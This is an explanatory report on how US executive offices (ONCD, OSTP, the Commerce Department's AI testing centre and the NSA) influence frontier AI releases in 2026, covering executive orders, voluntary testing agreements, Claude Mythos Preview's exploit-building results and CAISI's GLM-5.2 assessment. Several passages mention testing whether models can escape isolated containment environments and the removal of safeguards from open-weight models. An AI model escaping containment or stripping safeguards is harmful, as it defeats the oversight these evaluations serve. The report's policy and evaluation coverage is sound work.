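# How the US executive branch reviews frontier AI releases: the National Cyber Director, OSTP and the Commerce Department

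## Background: frontier models, staged release and the executive branch

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models, and no US federal statute requires them to get permission before releasing one. In 2026 the executive branch nevertheless began to influence when companies release frontier models and who gets them first. It used a voluntary framework, informal requests and, once, an export restriction.

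Several executive branch bodies take part in reviewing frontier AI releases. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates national cyber policy from the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises on and coordinates science and technology. The Commerce Department tests AI models and administers export controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, judges how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are.

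### How a model reaches the public

Companies rarely go from training a model to launching it publicly in one step. The process has five usual stages, though companies skip or merge some of them and no law sets their order.

1. Internal use. The company's own staff test the new model and often put it to work. Anthropic spent several weeks using its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before it announced the model on 7 April 2026.
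2. Government testing. A public body gets access and measures what the model can do. This can happen late: Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models both before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
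3. Trusted partners. Selected organisations get the model before its general release, typically so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have a similar tool.
4. Paid access. The company sells use of the model to a restricted group of customers, whose software sends requests to the model on the company's or a cloud provider's servers.
5. General availability. Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, usually with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

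Up to the fourth stage, the company knows which organisations have access and can cut any of them off. After general availability it relies much more on automated safeguards, so a government worried about misuse has most to gain by acting earlier. It also has little time to act. According to a tracker cited by the trade publication R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in early 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A month-long review would take up more than half of the 49-day gap.

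Some models never reach general release. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), where it stated that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Partners would first draw on up to $100 million in free usage credits, then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Restricted access has continued after the original programme. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers that give security professionals its most capable models with fewer of the blocking safeguards. Whether a model is available, and with which safeguards, can therefore depend on the customer.

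### Offices, departments and executive orders

ONCD and OSTP belong to the Executive Office of the President, which dates from 1939. Relyea (2008), in *The Executive Office of the President*, describes it as a group of federal agencies immediately serving the President. Such offices get their influence largely from working close to the President. Their staff can bring agencies together, comment on drafts and advise him, so agencies have good reason to listen to them.

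A department such as Commerce is a much larger organisation under a Secretary, and Congress has given it powers over people outside the government. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, can require an exporter to obtain a licence, and an exporter who ships without one faces penalties. The distinction is not absolute, because Congress also created ONCD and OSTP by statute, and much of Commerce's work, including NIST's work on AI, involves no power to compel anybody. The important difference for a company is whether a statute lets the body give it an order and punish it for disobeying.

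The President can direct all of these bodies through an executive order, a signed written instruction. In *Executive Orders*, a legal overview for Congress, Richards (2021) explains that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. This requirement seldom prevents a President from giving instructions inside the government, such as telling agencies to write a plan, consult one another or build a test. George Washington issued one of the first such orders when he asked the heads of his departments for a clear account of their affairs.

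The president's power over private companies is more limited. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills.

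Courts have since relied mostly on a separate opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson wrote that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is hard to predict. His power is lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had provided methods of seizure that Truman had not used.

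If a President ordered a laboratory not to release a model and cited no statute, the order would fall in Jackson's "zone of twilight" at best, and the laboratory would have a respectable case in court. The same order would be on stronger legal ground if a statute supported it. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to prioritise contracts for national defence, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 President Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry processors running during the COVID-19 pandemic.

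Even if an order has a good statutory basis, companies can challenge in court what an agency does to carry it out, and, as Richards notes, a later President can generally revoke it. An official needs no statute to ask a company to delay a release, though the company can decline. This is presumably one reason so much US policy on frontier models has been voluntary.

### The earlier arrangements, 2023 to 2025

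The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, which it announced on 21 July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

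The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Among other things, the testers would check whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and to publish reports on significant new releases.

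Where these promises mentioned particular models, they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as reference points. A company that caught up with the leader could argue that its model was not covered. The companies did not promise to show models to the government before release, and the text set no penalty for breaking a promise. The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

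A binding obligation followed within months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), he instructed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The companies had to report on three matters:

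- their training activities and how they protected them;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.

Until Commerce defined a better threshold, the order applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

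Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government but not to wait for an answer, and it gave no official the power to stop a release. Critics still thought Biden had gone too far. The Mercatus Center, a think tank, argued that he lacked the statutory authority for parts of the order, because Congress meant the Defense Production Act for national defence and earlier Presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises. The order described the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. That purpose is very different from allocating scarce materials, though asking companies for information burdens them less than directing their production. Neither side disputed that the government needs a statute to impose a duty on private companies.

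The argument soon stopped mattering in practice, because President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

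Fifteen months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided on its own to give access only to selected organisations. They included eleven named launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it limited access because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company had used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

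Finding a flaw helps the people who have to repair it. Turning the flaw into a working attack is a separate skill, and Mythos Preview was much better at it than the previous model. Anthropic's security researchers had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in Firefox, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

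Those are the company's own measurements, and a company has some interest in presenting its product as extraordinary. The British government's AI Security Institute provides an outside check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over previous frontier models. The institute later reported that a newer version completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts. However, the network had no active defenders and the attacker started with access to it, so the result does not show how the model would perform against a well-guarded bank.

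On 22 May, a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results from actual use. Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had by then found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some of these ratings may be too high. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62%, or just over a thousand, deserved the rating.

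Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays a different objection from sceptics, who observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair point against treating Mythos Preview as uniquely dangerous, but it is hardly reassuring for a government, because it means that one company's restraint could not contain the capability. The British testers found that GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI limited a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners.

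Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials, but no statute required it to get their approval. The company decided to withhold the model, and it set the price and security conditions for access. On 2 June it announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The same day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A law-firm analysis republished on Mondaq credits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI.

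Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The next company to build one may be less cautious or may disagree about the danger. That raises the question of who in the government would have a say over the release.

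## What the National Cyber Director and OSTP can and cannot do

ONCD and OSTP coordinate policy, which means getting agencies to use their existing powers consistently. They do not set rules that bind companies or anyone else outside the government. Neither office's statute lets its director hold back an AI model. Each statute does give its office some influence inside the government, though on different subjects.

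### The two statutes

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) through section 1752 of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, a section codified as *National Cyber Director*. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at any time. The Director is the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. He leads coordination of national cyber policy across agencies, reviews their budget proposals and prepares the government's response to major cyberattacks.

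The statute does not mention AI, but two of its clauses cover it fairly well. Under the first, the Director advises on emerging technology that could strengthen or weaken the country's cyber defences, which includes Mythos Preview. Under the second, he is to "coordinate and consult with private sector leaders" on cybersecurity and emerging technology, in support of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies. This gives him good reason to contact an AI laboratory, but no power to make it agree to what he asks.

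The National Cyber Director can hire up to 75 people outside the usual rules on federal employment and pay. He can also borrow staff from other agencies, including the intelligence agencies, for up to three years.

OSTP is much older. President Nixon abolished its predecessor in 1973, and President Ford chose to create the new office by legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020). Ford signed the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976* on 11 May of that year. Under the Act, the director's "primary function" is to advise on the scientific and technological side of issues that reach the highest levels of government. The director also evaluates the federal research effort, helps with research budgets and helps the President coordinate research programmes.

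One of the director's lesser duties is to periodically review statutes and regulations that may interfere with desirable innovation and recommend which to drop or change.

OSTP is a small office. In February 2020 it had 71 staff, 34 of them on loan from other agencies, and Congress gave it about $5.5 million a year. Those figures are old, but they give a rough sense of its size. An office that small would struggle to test a frontier model by itself, so it has to rely on agencies with laboratories and specialists.

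### One person with two jobs

Presidents can also appoint an Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), a personal adviser who needs no Senate confirmation. Presidents Clinton and Obama gave this title to their OSTP directors. George W. Bush appointed no APST, and Trump's OSTP director in 2020 did not hold the title. As of 2020, no President had appointed different people to the two jobs.

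Michael Kratsios is now both the director of OSTP and the White House science and technology adviser. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) uses both titles for him. The distinction matters for oversight by Congress, though it hardly matters in everyday politics.

Congress expects the head of an office it created by statute to testify when asked. It has more difficulty getting testimony from an adviser whose only job is to counsel the President. The executive branch has claimed that Congress cannot compel the President's close advisers to testify. Congressional committees have rejected that claim, as had the only court to address it directly when the Congressional Research Service published its report. OSTP stated in 2012 that no Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST) had ever declined to testify, so the dispute had been largely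 theoretical for science advisers.

Congress can summon the OSTP director, but if he is also an assistant to the President, it may not learn what he told the President in that role. Kratsios appeared before a House subcommittee on 14 January 2026, and members asked him about federal agencies' use of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that Kratsios denied any personal involvement in the purchase and declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the President or the Justice Department.

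Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires other officials to consult the APST and never mentions OSTP. If Trump gave the APST title to somebody else, that person would take over this role without a Senate vote, and Kratsios could truthfully tell a committee that the role was no longer his. Congress could create the APST post in statute and require Senate confirmation, but a President could then leave the post empty and give a trusted adviser a slightly different title.

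Members of Congress can also write letters to officials, who don't have to do what the letters ask. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the President's new task force on superintelligence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the senators wanted agencies to test models more rigorously, including whether they can escape the isolated environments in which companies test them.

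Oversight of ONCD is simpler because the order refers to the National Cyber Director by his statutory title, the Senate confirms him to that job, and the statute requires him to report to Congress every year on cyber threats and new technologies.

### Five powers

Five powers matter most to an office that wants to influence a model's release. The National Cyber Director and OSTP have the first two, partial access to the third and neither of the last two.

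| Power | ONCD | OSTP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convene agencies | Yes, on cyber policy: 6 U.S.C. 1500(c)(1)(C) | Yes, on research and technology: 42 U.S.C. 6613(b)(4) and 6614(a)(1) |
| Review budgets | Yes, as an adviser to agency heads: 1500(c)(1)(C)(iii) | Yes, as a helper to the budget office: 6613(b)(3) |
| See classified test results | No right in its statute; a consulting role in Executive Order 14409, section 3(a) | No right among the director's statutory functions; the order gives the APST a consulting role |
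| Bind another agency | No: 1500(f)(1) preserves agency heads' authority | No: the director's functions are advisory |
| Bind a company | No | No |

ONCD's power to convene suits AI security well because the Director can bring together the agencies that defend networks, test models and collect intelligence, and start joint projects with them. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) mentions a pilot on defence infrastructure that ONCD runs with the Defense Department and CISA, and another for rural hospitals.

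OSTP's power to convene fits AI releases slightly awkwardly, because the statute concerns the federal government's own scientific work, not a private company's product launch. In practice OSTP relies on its broad duty to advise on national security and on any further tasks the President assigns. Its usual forum is the National Science and Technology Council, which President Clinton set up by executive order in 1993 and which the APST manages. The President formally chairs the council, but he and Cabinet members rarely attend, and OSTP's staff do most of the work with agency officials.

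The National Cyber Director and OSTP can influence agency budgets, but neither has the final say. The National Cyber Director tells agency heads whether their proposals fit national cyber policy, and they may disagree. OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, issue a joint memorandum on research priorities. OSTP then advises agencies as they prepare their proposals and helps OMB review them. The President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. The National Cyber Director or OSTP could use this process to argue for more money for AI testing, which might matter a good deal over several years, but the process is too slow to affect a release planned for next month.

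Access to classified results depends mainly on the President. The order requires the Director of the NSA to consult the National Cyber Director and the APST when deciding whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA would struggle to consult them sensibly without showing them some of the evidence, but the order does not specify what they get to see, and a duty to consult them does not oblige the NSA to hand over every test result. ONCD's statute also forbids the National Cyber Director to change the classification of intelligence or direct an intelligence activity, so he could not order the NSA to rerun a test or publish its findings.

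Neither office can give orders to another agency. The National Cyber Director can recommend changes to an agency's policies, staffing and spending, but his statute does not change any agency head's authority. He needs an agency's consent even to borrow its facilities. CISA, by contrast, can issue "binding operational directives" that civilian agencies must follow. In June, Trump told the Secretary of Homeland Security to release such directives through CISA and to consult the National Cyber Director. The Congressional Research Service states that OSTP's director has no direct authority over federal agencies.

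An agency may follow the White House's wishes anyway. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that a White House office had become an informal supervisor of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Officials there had recently been asked to report to that office informally, according to *AP sources* (2026), as carried by PBS News. If the report is right, the White House gained influence over the centre without any change in the law.

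ONCD's statute lets the Director issue "such rules and regulations as may be necessary" to carry out his functions, which are to advise, coordinate, review and report. Although the clause looks like a power over companies, a rule requiring a laboratory to delay a model would need a function that the statute does not contain, and a court would be very unlikely to find one there.

The President could get round the problem by delegating a suitable power, if another statute already gives him one. Federal law lets him delegate his statutory functions to Senate-confirmed officials, so he could in principle let either director use his powers under the Defense Production Act. He would have to delegate to Kratsios as director of OSTP, since the APST is not a Senate-confirmed post. Executive Order 14409 makes no such delegation, and its section on frontier models disclaims any authority to create a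 mandatory licence.

OSTP can develop a policy and argue for it, but cannot issue a binding rule itself. One example is a November 2026 proposal to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people who said OSTP and the Treasury had discussed the idea. To make disclosure compulsory for a company such as Airbnb, the administration would have to find a body with the legal authority to issue the rule. It was unclear whether the proposal would reach formal rulemaking.

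### What the two directors want

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, supports testing models but is wary of regulation. On 1 October 2026 he spoke approvingly of companies working with CAISSI on evaluations, including tests of safeguards and of the isolated environments used to contain models. But he warned that once the government intervenes, it tends to "adjust the dials directly" and has trouble stopping. Starks also quotes him as saying this would slow innovation now. Two days earlier Cairncross had rejected a uniform "top-down regulatory regime", MeriTalk reported in *Cairncross*.

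His office's conduct is in some tension with this position. In June, ONCD and OSTP had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, according to a single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Choosing who may use a new product is fairly close to adjusting the dials. Cairncross could reply that a temporary request is better than a permanent rule and that OpenAI was free to refuse, but this reply works only if refusing was a realistic option.

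Kratsios has emphasized the companies' own responsibility more. In a Fox News interview in September, he argued that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe should stop, and that nobody needs to force it to. He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (凤凰网, 2026) relays Business Insider's account of the interview.

His argument covers a company that is worried about its own model. It is little help when the company is confident and the government is worried, which is the situation pre-release testing is meant to catch. The government then has to rely on the tools he mentioned, and his office does not hold the ones that can compel a company.

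### Does access to the President make up for the lack of legal power?

Legal authority may not fully explain the influence of these offices, because companies and agencies may assume that the President backs the officials who work close to him. The Congressional Research Service found that OSTP's influence had varied with the President, the director and their rapport, although its statute had stayed much the same. These officials' access to the President also helps explain why OpenAI planned a limited release of GPT-5.6 while telling the government that it did not want such releases to become the long-term approach.

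If access to the President is what counts, the power does not really lie with ONCD or OSTP. David Sacks gave up his post as the President's AI and cryptocurrency czar in May 2026 but remained co-chair of an outside advisory council on science and technology, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* relays reports from several media outlets that Sacks personally pressed his objections to the planned AI order on Trump. According to the same article, Trump called off a signing ceremony in late May, saying that he disliked parts of the text. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days to review a model, while the order he signed set a limit of 30 days.

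This does not show how much Sacks changed. But he evidently did not need to run a White House office to get a hearing, and the two directors had to compete with others for the President's attention. Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, led the administration's work on AI policy that spring and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April.

Access to the President also does not let Cairncross or Kratsios impose a legal penalty on a company that refuses a request. They can ask again, and the President can criticise the company in public, which may be unpleasant enough to change its mind, but only an agency with the legal power to penalise the company can do so. By the time the request to OpenAI became public, a Commerce Department directive had already led Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI therefore had reason to consider possible action by the Commerce Department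 as well as the two officials' standing with the President.

### A precedent: public access to research

OSTP has previously changed the behaviour of private organisations without regulating them. In February 2013 its director, John Holdren, issued a memorandum telling every agency that spent at least $100 million a year on research to develop a policy for giving the public access to the results. At the time, people could read much of this taxpayer-funded research only by subscribing to expensive journals.

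Holdren had no authority over universities or publishers and did not claim any in his memorandum. OSTP supplied a common policy and the President's backing, but the agencies funded the research and could make public access a condition of their grants. Publishers then had to adapt to the terms researchers had accepted. The process took years, partly because each agency had to write and carry out its own plan.

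This method is harder to use on a frontier AI company. Such a company does not depend on federal research grants to stay in business, and a few years is a long time when leading laboratories release new models every couple of months. If the company rejects a request from ONCD or OSTP, the two offices need an agency with other leverage over the company, such as a government contract it wants to keep or an export licence it needs. The Commerce Department administers many of those licences and runs the centre that tests the models.

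## The Commerce Department as tester: from CAISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the department's standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" that September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

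Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break with regulation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as promising that "we're not going to regulate it", although he also said that people want somewhere to find out whether a model is safe. A year later, the renamed centre was still testing models mainly for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

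NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks. The centre's staff develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. They also assess foreign models and are supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which suggests that the centre is not meant to be a regulator itself.

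Nothing on this list lets the centre forbid a release or order a company to submit a model. The centre also had no statute of its own as of May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing but had passed none. An administration can therefore rename the centre or redirect its work without asking Congress.

### How a testing agreement works

The centre signs an agreement with each company. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first ones in 2024 and renegotiated them under Trump. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the renegotiation was meant to align the terms with Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also built on earlier partnerships.

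Before release, the company gives the testers access to the model. It doesn't have to hand over the weights. For a comparison CAISI published in July, staff queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the testers learn something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written one.

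Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The centre can test the model again after release, which is useful because the public version may have different safeguards from the version the government saw, and users may have found ways around them.

The results go to officials and, at least in part, to the company, since one stated purpose of the agreements is to encourage voluntary improvements to products. The public has no right to see them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Officials have not said that a company must wait for the results, or fix what the testers find, before it launches.

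The administration has not disclosed the detailed terms of the agreements, so it is unclear how either side can leave. No statute required the companies to sign, so a company that left would at worst be breaking a contract, though it might hesitate to annoy a department that also administers export controls. The government's commitment also looks fairly loose. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

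Signing a testing deal does not protect a company from the rest of the government either. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, when Anthropic's renegotiated testing deal became public.

### Meta and the missing signature

Tom's Hardware concluded in May that every major US frontier laboratory was now taking part, but that count left out Meta. On 24 June, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that the government was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) described the same pressure from the White House, and the quotation in its title suggests that an agreement was close.

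It is unclear whether Meta ever signed, and no report of a signature appears to have been published by 4 December 2026. The company could have signed quietly, since the Commerce Department publishes little about these agreements, but both sides would have had good reason to announce it.

The centre had little leverage of its own over Meta, which is presumably why the White House made the request. Government purchasing is one possible source of leverage. According to NIST, the centre helps evaluate AI systems during procurement under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. A company that wants federal customers therefore has some reason to cooperate with the testers. This reason is weaker for Meta than for most of its rivals because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

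### What the centre measures: the GLM-5.2 assessment

The centre needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the staff downloaded it, ran it on their own cloud servers and compared it with leading American models. To check that they had set it up correctly, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results.

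The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
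| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 kept up in science and mathematics, where all four models score above 90% and the tests no longer distinguish them well. It was far behind on ExploitBench and PortBench. For each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and it earns credit for each step towards full control of the program. The margins of error on that test are only about one percentage point, too small to explain the gap.

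PortBench is probably the most useful row for checking a developer's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not released it, so developers cannot have trained on it. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than even the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI also combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models into one scale of overall capability. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model succeeds at the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On the published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve that task about 91% of the time.

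By this measure, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks, which is useful because a model can be good at mathematics and mediocre at hacking. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, released in February.

The staff then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten long exploit-building tasks that lacked an openly malicious framing. Even the safeguards that worked offer limited protection, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove them.

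Such numbers have two limits as a basis for a decision about a release. First, CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the American models without the outer layer of filters but with their trained-in refusals intact, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get out of those models. Second, the assessment came out a month after Z.ai had released its model, so it could only inform people who were thinking of using the model.

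### DualChem

The centre also develops new tests with private partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI produced with the centre. They worked under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale asked which national security field to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

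The DualChem benchmark contains realistic chemistry questions that either a legitimate chemist or a would-be poisoner might ask, such as one about a synthesis process that could yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly contained plainly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship.

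These figures come from Scale, which would like to build similar tests for the government in other fields. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check. The benchmark can show that a model knows things a novice does not, but not whether the novice, given correct answers, could complete a synthesis in the laboratory.

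### The halt in public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* points out. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a secondary summary, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction.

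If that is right, it was a case of influence without authority, since Lutnick could presumably have told the centre to keep publishing. The centre's staff were in a weak position to resist on their own, because no statute protected them and the White House had removed their previous director in April.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, seems to have reached the same conclusion about who was in charge. He addressed his 26 June letter to Cairncross and to Kratsios at OSTP, and only copied Lutnick. Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He accepted a role for the NSA, and asked only that the centre keep working alongside it and publish "to the extent possible".

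There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out might help attackers choose their tools, and the order gives the NSA a classified benchmark for such assessments. But that case is weaker for a model that anyone can already download and test.

The halt was incomplete. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. It included scores for three American models, one of them the restricted Mythos Preview. By mid-November the centre had also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. The Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote that month that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

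The public's loss is harder to measure. The Standing claims that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations before the halt, but NIST's own figure was for completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also never included a promise to make results public, so CAISI probably published considerably fewer reports.

In a letter to Lutnick of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship by Chinese models, and why it still lacked a permanent leader (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment supports his first point. It covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda or censorship, although malign foreign influence is still one of the centre's official tasks.

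Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had asked the administration more broadly how it decides to limit access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days and called for a framework set in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

### Directors, money and the White House

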